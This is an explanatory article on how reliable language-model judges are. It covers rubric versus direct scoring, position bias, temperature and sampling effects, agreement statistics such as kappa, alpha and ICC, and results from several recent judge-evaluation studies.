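# How reliable are language-model judges? Model size, greedy scoring and sampled rubrics

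## How a judge model scores an answer, and what makes a score reliable

A judge model is a language model that scores or compares answers, usually ones written by another language model. Developers use judge models to test chatbots, summarizers and question-answering systems because human graders are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, miss much of what makes an open-ended answer good. Using a judge model is called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Like any measuring instrument, a judge model can be tested on whether it gives the same answer the same score twice and whether that score is right.

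### One answer, scored two ways

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why bread dough rises, and it replies, "Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. The gas forms bubbles, and the dough swells." A developer can send a judge model a prompt containing the question, the reply, and an instruction to rate the answer from 1 to 5. If the judge model returns only a 4, the developer can't tell from the score why the answer lost a point.

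The developer can also supply a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, here with weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge model's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Names yeast as the cause | 3 | met |
| States that yeast produces carbon dioxide | 3 | met |
| Explains that gluten traps the gas | 2 | not met |
| Stays under fifty words | 2 | met |

The answer earns 8 of 10 points, a score of 0.8. The judge model now makes four small yes-or-no decisions instead of one large one, and a person can check each of them. But much of the judgment now happens when the rubric is written. If gluten had a weight of 5, the same four decisions would give 8 of 13, or 0.62.

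In a pairwise comparison, the other common design, the judge model reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. If the model tends to mark harshly, the harshness applies to both answers and cancels out. But the order of the answers can affect the verdict. To check for this, researchers swap the answers and repeat the comparison. The position flip rate is the share of comparisons in which a different answer wins after the swap.

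Order can affect the score even when the judge model scores a single answer, if the prompt also contains a reference answer. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used a metric that accounts for this by calling the judge model twice, with the reference and the answer in opposite orders. Each call returns 0, 2 or 4, and the software divides both numbers by 4 and averages them, so a 4 and a 2 give 0.75.

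### Where randomness enters

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software around it picks one. When the software samples, it draws a token at random in proportion to those probabilities. The temperature setting adjusts the probabilities before the draw, using a formula given in the next section. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most probable token, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of drawing at random, and sampling approaches the same behaviour as the temperature falls to zero.

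When the judge model reaches the score for the bread answer, it might put 55% on "4", 30% on "3" and 15% on "5". These probabilities are its score distribution. If the software samples from them unadjusted, about three runs in ten return a 3. Greedy decoding returns a 4 every time, so a developer who sees only the 4s cannot tell whether the model put 55% or 99% on "4".

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call this problem "fixed randomness". Fixing the temperature and the seed (the number that starts the random draw) makes the judge repeat the same output, but it doesn't make that output dependable. The term fits a locked seed better than greedy decoding, which picks the most likely score instead of drawing one at random. In both cases, a hundred identical reruns reveal no more about the score distribution than one run does.

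Writing a good rubric for every question takes expert time, so developers often hand that job to a language model too. The result is a pipeline with two stages:

1. A rubric generator receives the question, sometimes with a reference answer, and writes the criteria and their weights.
2. A judge model receives the question, the answer and the rubric, and marks each criterion. Software adds up the weights.

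The same model may write the rubric and judge the answer. Randomness can enter at either stage. If the rubric generator samples its tokens, it writes a somewhat different rubric each time, and each of these rubrics is called a rubric draw. If the judge model samples, its marks can vary even under the same rubric, and this variation is called judge noise. A common arrangement is to sample the rubric and then run the judge model at or near temperature zero.

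Suppose the generator writes a second rubric for the bread question, with four criteria: yeast (weight 2), carbon dioxide (3), gluten (4) and the fact that warmth speeds up rising (1). The answer meets the first two and scores 0.5. It scored 0.8 under the earlier rubric, and the judge model made no mistake either time. Rerunning the second stage three times under the first rubric gives 0.8 each time. These reruns don't measure between-rubric variation, which is the change in an answer's score when the generator writes the rubric again.

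UCSF's *Reliability and measurement error*, a teaching chapter on medical tests, gives the example of two observers who read the same mammogram films. Their agreement reflects only how people interpret an image, not how the technician took it, so it probably overstates the reliability of the whole procedure.

### Repeatability and validity

Repeatability is how consistently a judge model scores the same input. Papers also call it test-retest reliability or self-consistency. Validity is how well the scores reflect what they are meant to measure. Researchers mostly check validity by comparing the model's judgments with people's. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists the usual methods as correlation with human quality ratings, agreement with human preferences between two answers, and agreement with pooled human labels. When a question has a known correct answer, researchers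 can check the scores against that answer.

Papers define "reliability" differently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) divides it into four components: validity, resistance to bias, independence of errors between judges, and whether outsiders can audit the scoring. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty use the word for consistency alone, so a judge model that is always wrong in the same way counts as reliable. Readers therefore need to check what was measured when a judge is called "reliable".

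A judge can be perfectly repeatable and still no more accurate than chance. Imagine a judge that compares pairs of answers and always picks the first. If it judged 100 pairs five times each, and the better answer came first in 50 of them, its five verdicts would agree on every pair, but it would be right on only 50. Swapping the answers would change the winner in all 100 pairs, a position flip rate of 100%.

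Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, use the same imaginary judge to argue against reporting test-retest figures alone, and they found milder versions of it among real models. RewardBench, a widely used collection of answer pairs, always lists the better answer first, so a judge that always picks the first answer would score 100%. To prevent this, they shuffled the order of the answers within each pair. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found that two small models scoring single answers also nearly always repeated their scores but agreed only weakly with human raters.

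If a judge model's score for the same answer varies between 2 and 5 across runs, no single run can be a good guide to the answer's quality. Averaging many runs helps when the variation is random, but it does not correct an error that every run shares.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters, or two runs of one rater, give the same result. It is simple to read but can mislead. It can be too strict when scores on a fine scale must match exactly, so three runs that return 70, 70 and 71 count as disagreeing, just as 20, 50 and 90 do. It is too generous when there are only a few categories and most items fall into one of them. The UCSF chapter describes two radiologists who each call 5 of 200 x-rays abnormal but never pick the same one. Their agreement is still 95%, because both call the other 190 normal.

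Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement to expect from two raters who hand out labels at random but keep their own overall proportions, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance. Suppose a judge model and a human each decide whether 200 answers meet one criterion:

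| | Human: met | Human: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model: met | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Judge model: not met | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The judge model and the human agree on 120 + 30 = 150 of the 200 answers, so p_o is 0.75. The judge model marks 80% of the answers "met" and the human marks 65%. By chance, both would mark "met" in 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.52 of cases and "not met" in 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.07, so p_e is 0.59. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or 0.39, which means their agreement is 39% of the way from chance to perfect. The table also shows that the judge model was more lenient than the human in 40 of the 50 disagreements, which kappa doesn't capture.

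The radiologists have a kappa of about zero. The judge that always picks the first answer also has a kappa of about zero, because it agrees with people half the time, which is the rate expected by chance.

How large kappa should be depends on personal judgment and the stakes. On a popular scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". McHugh, writing about people who collect medical data, considers this scale far too lenient and treats anything below 0.60 as inadequate. She also doubts kappa's correction for chance agreement, since trained raters seldom guess, and recommends reporting percent agreement alongside kappa.

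The gap between raw agreement and kappa reflects only the correction for chance if both numbers come from the same items. With three equally common labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78. Norman and colleagues report 85% agreement but a kappa near 0.48 on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human verdicts. The most likely reason is that their agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, so the correction for chance explains only part of the gap.

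Plain kappa treats all disagreements equally, so on a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 counts the same as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, but its value depends so much on the weights that it is hard to interpret without knowing them. In one data set in the UCSF chapter, mothers and clinicians rated girls' physical development in five stages. Kappa was 0.54 without weights, 0.72 with linear weights and 0.86 with quadratic weights.

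### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Kappa in its basic form handles two raters and unordered categories. Krippendorff's alpha (α) takes any number of raters, categories or numeric scores, and data with gaps, which makes it convenient for five reruns of one judge model or for a panel of several. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item. D_e is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole data set, regardless of item. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six, so D_o is 0.4. Of the 20 labels, 14 are 0 and 6 are 1, and two labels picked at random differ with probability 0.442, which is D_e. Alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e = 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095, so 60% agreement here is barely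 better than chance.

For numeric scores, disagreement is the squared difference between two ratings, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. The choice of scale also changes the result. In another of Krippendorff's examples, with four observers and some missing ratings, alpha is 0.743 if the numbers are treated as labels and 0.849 if they are treated as quantities.

A high alpha among judge models doesn't show that their scores are valid. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, three judge models agreed with one another much more than three human annotators did, but their scores followed the human average only weakly. That average was itself unreliable because the annotators hardly agreed on exact scores, so even an ideal judge would have followed it only loosely.

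The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses a similar idea in variances. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For a judge model, the variance of interest is the real spread between answers, and the rest is noise. If answers differ with a variance of 1.0 and reruns add a variance of 0.25, the ICC is 1.0/1.25, or 0.8. If the same judge model scores answers that are closer in quality, with a variance of 0.25 between them, the ICC drops to 0.5 although the judge model is no noisier. ICCs from different sets of answers are therefore not directly comparable.

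The ICC also comes in several versions. The consistency version ignores a constant gap between raters, while the absolute-agreement version counts it as error. Liljequist and colleagues recommend computing both, because a clear difference between them is a sign of systematic bias. Many papers report only "the ICC" without specifying the version. *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients* (Qin, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) found no consensus among measurement specialists on which formula suits repeated testing.

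### Why a correlation cannot detect severity

Severity is a judge model's systematic tendency to score higher or lower than a reference. Take four answers that a human scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge model that scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The measures give very different pictures of these eight numbers:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.23 |
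| Krippendorff's alpha, numeric scores | 0.71 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |

The Pearson correlation is perfect because its formula subtracts each rater's own average, which removes the extra point. It also divides by each rater's own spread, so a judge model that squeezes all its scores into the range from 3 to 4 can also reach 1.00. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't detect these differences either. Han and colleagues give this as their reason for requiring agreement as well as a high correlation. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), for example, two judge models' scores correlated at 0.895 while their averages differed by 0.122.

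A constant shift in scores doesn't affect how systems rank if the same judge model scores all of them, but it does matter when a score has to reach a pass mark. With a pass mark of 4, the human in the example passes one answer and the judge model passes two.

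## How the judge's probabilities become one score

A judge model assigns a probability to each possible score, and developers usually keep only the most probable score. Experiments since 2023 have mostly found that averaging the scores, weighted by their probabilities, matches human preferences better.

### The temperature formula

For every token that could come next, the model computes a number called a logit, written z. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

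p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the probability of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's unadjusted probabilities. Any other temperature has the same effect as raising each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. For example, a temperature of 0.5 squares them, which shrinks small probabilities more than large ones, and a temperature of 2 takes their square roots.

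Take two answers to the same question, A and B, and suppose the judge model has these probabilities at T = 1:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Other temperatures change B's probabilities as follows:

| Temperature | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
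| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 3.21 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 3.62 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 3.70 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 3.67 | 0.96 |

In every row, 3 is the most probable score, followed by 4, 5 and 2. Raising positive numbers to the same positive power never changes their order. So if the judge model writes its score straight away, temperature changes how often the less probable scores come up, but not which score is the most probable.

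Scores can still vary between runs at a temperature of 0.1. B gets a 4 in about one run in five, because 3 and 4 were nearly equally likely before the temperature adjustment. The mean also drops towards 3 as the temperature falls, so averaging runs at 0.1 gives about 3.2, even with many runs, rather than the 3.7 implied by the unadjusted probabilities.

### Four ways to extract a score

Greedy decoding gives both answers a score of 3, even though the judge model assigns a 55% probability to a score of 4 or 5 for answer B and only 30% for answer A.

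The probability-weighted mean multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results. For A this is 2 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.10, or 3.1. For B it is 3.7. Both numbers come from a single run, without random sampling. The software has to read the token probabilities, and the calculation assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

If the software has access only to the judge's text, it can sample several scores and average them. A single sampled score for B has a standard deviation of 0.84, so it is unreliable. If the software draws one score for each answer, B scores higher 54.5% of the time, the two tie 26.5% of the time, and A scores higher 19% of the time. The mean of 20 samples for B has a standard deviation of 0.84/√20, or about 0.19. With 20 samples of each answer, A's mean exceeds B's in less than 2% of trials.

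Majority voting also uses several samples, but keeps only the most frequent score. In a batch of 20 samples for B, the 4s outnumber the 3s about a third of the time, so the result can still change from batch to batch. With more samples, the vote settles on 3 for both answers, the same score greedy decoding gave in one run.

| Method | Needs token probabilities | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
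| Most probable score | no | 3 | 3 |
| Probability-weighted mean | yes | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Mean of 20 samples | no | 3.1, give or take 0.21 | 3.7, give or take 0.19 |
| Majority vote of 20 samples | no | most often 3, sometimes 2 | most often 3, often 4 |

The same choice arises when a judge model marks the criteria of a rubric. In the bread example, suppose the model is certain that three of the criteria are met but gives gluten, which has a weight of 2 out of 10, a 40% probability of being "met". Greedy decoding marks it "not met" every time, and the answer scores 0.80. Sampling gives 1.00 in 40% of runs and 0.80 in the rest. Weighting by probability gives 0.88.

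### The mean against the most probable score

The mode is the most probable value. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared it with the probability-weighted mean. They used RewardBench (2,985 answer pairs in their version) and 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which the human verdicts were unanimous. Their judges were GPT-4o and three small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each judge scored answers one at a time, scored two together, or gave a preference between two. A judge earned one point for picking the correct winner and half a point for a tie.

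The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, counting each category of RewardBench separately. Using only the overall result for each benchmark, it won 42 of 48. The table gives the RewardBench accuracy when the judge scored one answer at a time from 1 to 9, either with a short explanation first or with the score alone:

| Judge model | Explanation first: mode | Explanation first: mean | Score only: mode | Score only: mean |
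|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Most of the gain from using the mean seems to come from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean favoured the better answer in 72% of those pairs. Since a tie already counts as half a point, breaking the ties adds roughly 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, out of a total gain of 4.0. Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35% of pairs, and the same calculation gives 6 to 7 points of its 7-point gain.

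A finer scale doesn't reliably reduce ties. When Wang and colleagues let the judges score from 1 to 99, the share of ties under greedy decoding fell to 24% for Llama but rose to 20% for GPT-4o. Rounding the mean to a whole number removed most of its benefit, with GPT-4o dropping from 88.0% to 85.2%. The exact kind of average mattered much less. They tried several other ways of comparing two whole distributions, including one that penalises answers with a risk of a low score, and GPT-4o stayed between 87.8% and 88.4% with all of them.

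### Ratings from inside the model

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how unstable single sampled ratings are. They had 12 open judge models rate responses to 5,000 prompts from a collection of preference data, rating each response ten times at temperature 0.7, and counted how often a rating matched the most frequent of the ten. The two most consistent judges, which have about 70 billion parameters, matched it between 70% and 80% of the time. Two of the smallest, Prometheus-v2 7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, matched it between 40% and 50% of the time. These figures are slightly inflated, because each rating also helps determine the most frequent rating it is compared with. At the same temperature, answer B would get its most probable score about 44% of the time.

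Ties were common here as well. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave the response that GPT-4 preferred a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and an equal score in 42.5%. A scale from 1 to 10 reduced ties to 27%.

Girrbach and colleagues then tried three kinds of "latent" rating, which use numbers from inside the model in place of its written score:

- The probability-weighted mean of the possible scores.
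- The probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether the response is good.
- The output of a probe, a small classifier that they trained on the model's internal activations at the point where it would write the rating.

The weighted mean and the "yes" probability generally matched or beat ordinary ratings from 1 to 10 at picking the better of two responses, by up to 5 percentage points on average, even though random tie-breaking helped the ordinary ratings. At matching people's or GPT-4's ratings of single responses, the weighted mean and the ordinary rating were about equally good, with correlations near 0.6 for the stronger judges. The "yes" probability did worse because it was nearly always close to 0 or 1.

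These methods also depend on the model assigning sensible probabilities to the possible answers. Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, failed with both the weighted mean and the "yes" question because it didn't follow the new prompts. The probes still recovered a useful signal from it, but they require training data and access to the model's internals, so they can't be used with most commercial models.

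A 40% probability on "3" does not mean that 40% of people would give the answer a 3. In *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address this by training the judge so that its score distribution matches the spread of human ratings.

### What changes when the judge explains first

Many prompts ask the judge model to write an explanation before its score. The softmax formula still applies to each token, but it no longer fixes the order of the final scores. The model writes each token after reading everything it has written so far, so a different first word can lead to a different explanation and a different score. The overall probability of a score s is a sum over all the explanations e that the model might write:

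P(s) = Σ_e P(e) × P(s | e)

Suppose a judge model opens its explanation with praise 55% of the time and with a criticism 45% of the time. After praise it gives a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. After a criticism it always gives a 3. At temperature 1 the probability of a 4 is 0.55 × 0.6, or 0.33, so a 3 is twice as likely. Greedy decoding picks the more probable opening, praise, and then the more probable score after it, a 4. At temperature 0.1 the model gives a 4 87% of the time. In this example, lowering the temperature changes which score is most probable, and greedy decoding returns the score that is less likely at temperature 1.

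Reading the token probabilities after the explanation doesn't solve this, because they apply only to the one explanation the model happened to write. By then, they also tend to be concentrated around one score. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o's scores for single RewardBench answers had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points on the 1-to-9 scale without an explanation and 0.3 points with one. With less spread, the mean adds less information beyond the most likely score. Across the four judges in the table above, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for the mean, but only 1.4 points for the mode.

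Explanations did help small models that had to say which of two answers they preferred. Without one, Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, even with the mean. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding for the explanation, so they saw only one explanation per answer and could not measure how much the score would vary with a different one. The narrow spread therefore doesn't show that a judge which explains itself is more repeatable. To measure that, a developer has to sample the explanation and the score together several times.

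### When the interface hides the probabilities

Some commercial interfaces return only text, without probabilities. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) had this problem with GPT-4, and its workaround is now common: sample 20 scores at temperature 1 and average them. The team was scoring summaries and chatbot replies. One digit, such as 3, often dominated the scores, and the models returned whole numbers even when asked for decimals, so the team used the probability-weighted mean. They got the probabilities directly from GPT-3.5, and for GPT-4 they used the share of the 20 samples that got each score. Their prompt included evaluation steps that a model had written beforehand but asked for the score alone, so the 20 samples estimated the same probabilities that the interface did not return.

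*G-EVAL* made the weighted mean popular, but it offers limited evidence for averaging GPT-4's samples. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, the weighted mean raised GPT-3.5's average rank correlation with people from 0.346 to 0.401. For GPT-4, averaging 20 samples raised it only from 0.502 to 0.514. On another measure, Kendall's tau, GPT-4 did better without averaging (0.446) than with it (0.418). Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, which are common with whole-number scores and which tau counts neither for nor against the judge.

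Later evidence for averaging sampled scores is stronger. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the mean of sampled scores beat greedy scoring with both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested newer judges on RewardBench 2, where the judge has to give the best of four responses the highest score. They prompted the judges to write a short explanation before scoring, so each sample included a new one. Averaging eight samples at temperature 1 raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 72.3% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4's share of ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5%, and since every tie counted as a mistake, this drop could account for its entire gain in accuracy.

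A developer who can't see the probabilities can therefore get most of the benefit by sampling, preferably at temperature 1, because a lower temperature pulls the average towards the mode. The number of samples needed depends on how small a difference matters. For answer B, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.49 with three samples, 0.30 with eight and 0.19 with 20. Halving the last figure would take 80 samples. Lail and Markham got most of their improvement from the first three samples. If the interface can return several outputs for one prompt, the developer pays for the prompt only once, and eight samples cost about five times as much as one.

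In pairwise comparisons, where each sample is a vote for one answer or a tie, majority voting is the usual way to combine them. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, object that a 5-to-4 vote and a 9-to-0 vote then give the same result. Their alternative starts from the margin between the votes for the two answers, c₊ and c₋:

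s = ½ ln[(c₊ + 1) / (c₋ + 1)]

A 5-to-4 vote gives a margin of 0.09, and a 9-to-0 vote gives 1.15. A statistical model combines this margin with the share of tied votes to estimate how likely each verdict is (first answer, second answer or tie), and the software picks the verdict with the smallest expected error. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, increasing the votes from four to 12 reduced this method's error on all eight tasks, while majority voting got worse with more votes on six of them. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because its settings are fitted to a small set of pairs with known verdicts, which majority voting doesn't use.

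## What changing the temperature does to scores

In most experiments, lowering a judge model's temperature within the range developers normally use, 0 to 1, makes its scores more repeatable but hardly changes their validity. In one 2026 experiment, a judge agreed with experts much less often with greedy decoding, but the experiment's design makes it unclear how much of the drop came from temperature.

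Schroeder and Wood-Doughty tried to measure how temperature affects repeatability in 2024, using three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each judge picked the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times at each of five temperatures. Their measure, McDonald's omega, estimates how much of the variation in the choices comes from something all the runs share. At temperature zero, omega was exactly 1 for every judge and question set because all the runs were identical. Between 0.25 and 1.0, it neither rose nor fell consistently. On one set of reading questions, Gemma's omega fell from 0.77 to 0.64 as the temperature rose, while Llama's rose from 0.53 to 0.63. This may be partly because omega is suited to quantities, and the judges were choosing among the letters A to E, which stood for answers in random order.

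### From near zero to 1

In *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Li, Sleem and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg and ETH Zürich ran two main judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 3 27B, at temperatures of 0.01, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0. They repeated every judgment ten times with different seeds. They used a simpler measure of consistency, the share of neighbouring runs (the first and second, the second and third, and so on) that gave the same verdict.

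The judges worked in three formats. In two of them, they compared a pair of answers directly, and one of these (the reference format) also supplied a correct answer. In the single-answer format, they scored each answer from 1 to 10, and software compared the two scores to pick a winner. Each format had one prompt for the verdict alone and another for a short explanation followed by the verdict.

The table gives the results for 350 MT-Bench comparisons, where people had supplied the reference verdicts:

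| Format | Explanation first | Judge model | Agreement with people, 0.01 | Agreement with people, 1.0 | Consistency, 0.01 | Consistency, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | no | Qwen | 61% | 62% | 98% | 96% |
| Pairwise | no | Gemma | 59% | 59% | 100% | 99% |
| Pairwise | yes | Qwen | 59% | 59% | 94% | 90% |
| Pairwise | yes | Gemma | 56% | 56% | 99% | 96% |
| Reference | no | Qwen | 58% | 56% | 94% | 89% |
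| Reference | no | Gemma | 57% | 57% | 100% | 98% |
| Reference | yes | Qwen | 58% | 57% | 90% | 84% |
| Reference | yes | Gemma | 57% | 57% | 96% | 90% |
| Single answer | no | Qwen | 54% | 54% | 95% | 87% |
| Single answer | no | Gemma | 51% | 50% | 98% | 87% |
| Single answer | yes | Qwen | 54% | 53% | 91% | 82% |
| Single answer | yes | Gemma | 48% | 48% | 94% | 82% |

Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 1.0 lowered average consistency from 96% to 90%. Average agreement with people stayed at 56%, and no row's agreement changed by more than two points.

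Single-answer scoring lost the most consistency, 8 to 12 points, compared with 1 to 4 for pairwise verdicts. This is probably because the winner in single-answer scoring depends on two separate scores. If both answers usually get a 7, a single 8 turns a tie into a win.

Asking for an explanation made the judges less consistent in every format, even at a temperature of 0.01. It raised their agreement with people in only one case in the table, by one point. Sampling can hardly explain all the changes at 0.01. At that temperature the softmax formula raises probabilities to the power of 100, so a token that starts out 5% less likely than the most likely token is chosen less than 1% as often. Sampling therefore matters only when tokens are almost exactly tied. A long explanation gives more chances for such a tie, but scores also change for reasons unrelated to sampling, which the next section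 covers.

The team also tested 150 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. GPT-5.4 supplied the reference verdicts, with the answer key in its prompt. As temperature rose from 0.01 to 1.0, consistency fell by about 8 points and agreement with the reference verdicts by one or two. The largest drop in agreement was 6 points, for Qwen scoring single answers without an explanation. Low temperature may therefore help validity a little on questions like these, although the reference verdicts came from another model.

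### Above 1, the output starts to break

At a temperature of 3.0, average consistency on MT-Bench fell to 74% and agreement with people to 53%. Many outputs were also unusable. The judges had to write their verdicts in JSON, a data format in which one missing quotation mark can make the whole output unreadable to software. When Qwen explained its pairwise verdicts, the share of its outputs with format errors rose from 6% at a temperature of 1.0 to 37% at 3.0. Gemma's share rose from 0% to 7%.

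High temperatures break formatting because they boost tokens that are normally very unlikely. If the model gives the right punctuation mark a probability of 99.9% and splits the other 0.1% evenly among ten wrong tokens, a temperature of 3 lowers the right mark's probability to about 70%. An explanation adds many more tokens, and any of them can spoil the output. Formatting can also break for other reasons. On MMLU-Pro, a quarter of Qwen's pairwise outputs with an explanation were unreadable at a temperature of 0.01, while Gemma had no errors there.

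Li, Sleem and colleagues' formula for agreement counts an unreadable output as a disagreement, but their results don't fit it. At a temperature of 3.0, Qwen's explained pairwise verdicts agreed with people 53% of the time, though only 63% of the outputs were readable. Under the formula, the readable ones would have agreed 84% of the time, compared with about 61% at 0.01. So the published figures probably leave out most unreadable outputs. If they do, they understate the harm to a developer who needs a verdict on every answer.

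The team also estimated the effect of temperature statistically, comparing the three settings at 1.5 and above with the three below. The higher settings lowered consistency by 10 to 17 points and agreement by 1 to 3 points, depending on the model, format and prompt. This comparison supports the pattern in the table but doesn't help in choosing between 0 and 1, because both are in the lower group.

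After reading some of the outputs, the team concluded that judges analyse answers more thoroughly and are more indecisive at higher temperatures. They suggest that a majority vote over several high-temperature runs might beat a single low-temperature run, but they did not test this. Their printed examples also give little support for their conclusion. They describe one verdict at temperature 3.0 as a tie, but its text ends by preferring the second answer.

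### How repeatability varies by task

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, compared the repeatability of three judges across tasks. They ran each judge three times at a fixed temperature of 0.6, the default for all three. The judges decided whether each of the roughly 5,200 summaries in SummaC was factually consistent with its source, and chose between pairs of chatbot conversations in MT-Bench.

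On SummaC, the pair also compared the sampled runs with a run that had sampling switched off, which is greedy decoding. Accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common label. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across runs.

| Judge model | Alpha, MT-Bench | Alpha, SummaC | Accuracy, one sampled run | Accuracy, vote of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
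|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 59.1% ± 2.1 | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 69.8% ± 0.5 | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 79.4% ± 0.3 | 80.6% | 79.2% |

All three judges were less repeatable on MT-Bench than on SummaC. Even Qwen3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. On SummEval, where the judges rated news summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 repeated their scores well for coherence and factual consistency but very poorly for fluency. Alpha can exaggerate this difference if nearly every summary gets the same fluency score, because a few changed scores are then enough to make alpha low.

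Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching sampling off hurts performance. On the one benchmark where they measured this, greedy decoding scored only 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than a single sampled run, which is no more than one standard deviation between runs. It scored 1.4 to 3 points lower than a vote of three sampled runs. Voting can't improve greedy decoding because all three outputs would be identical.

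### Two studies where validity barely moved

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied whether judges match people better on a scale of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students scored 150 items from six benchmarks, on subjects such as toxic language, moral choices and summaries. As a check, the team had Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash score the items at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and computed the absolute-agreement ICC between each judge's scores and the average human score.

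Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.1 raised the ICC by less than 0.03 in five of six cases and lowered it by 0.02 in the sixth. The ICC followed no clear trend at the temperatures in between. On the scale of 0 to 100, Gemini's ICC was 0.77 at the two lowest temperatures, 0.70 at 0.7 and 0.78 at 1.0. With only 150 items, swings like these could easily be chance. The choice of scale made a slightly larger difference for Gemini, whose ICC at a temperature of 0.1 was 0.81 on the scale of 0 to 5 and 0.77 on the other two scales. The check covered only validity, so it doesn't show whether individual scores changed between runs.

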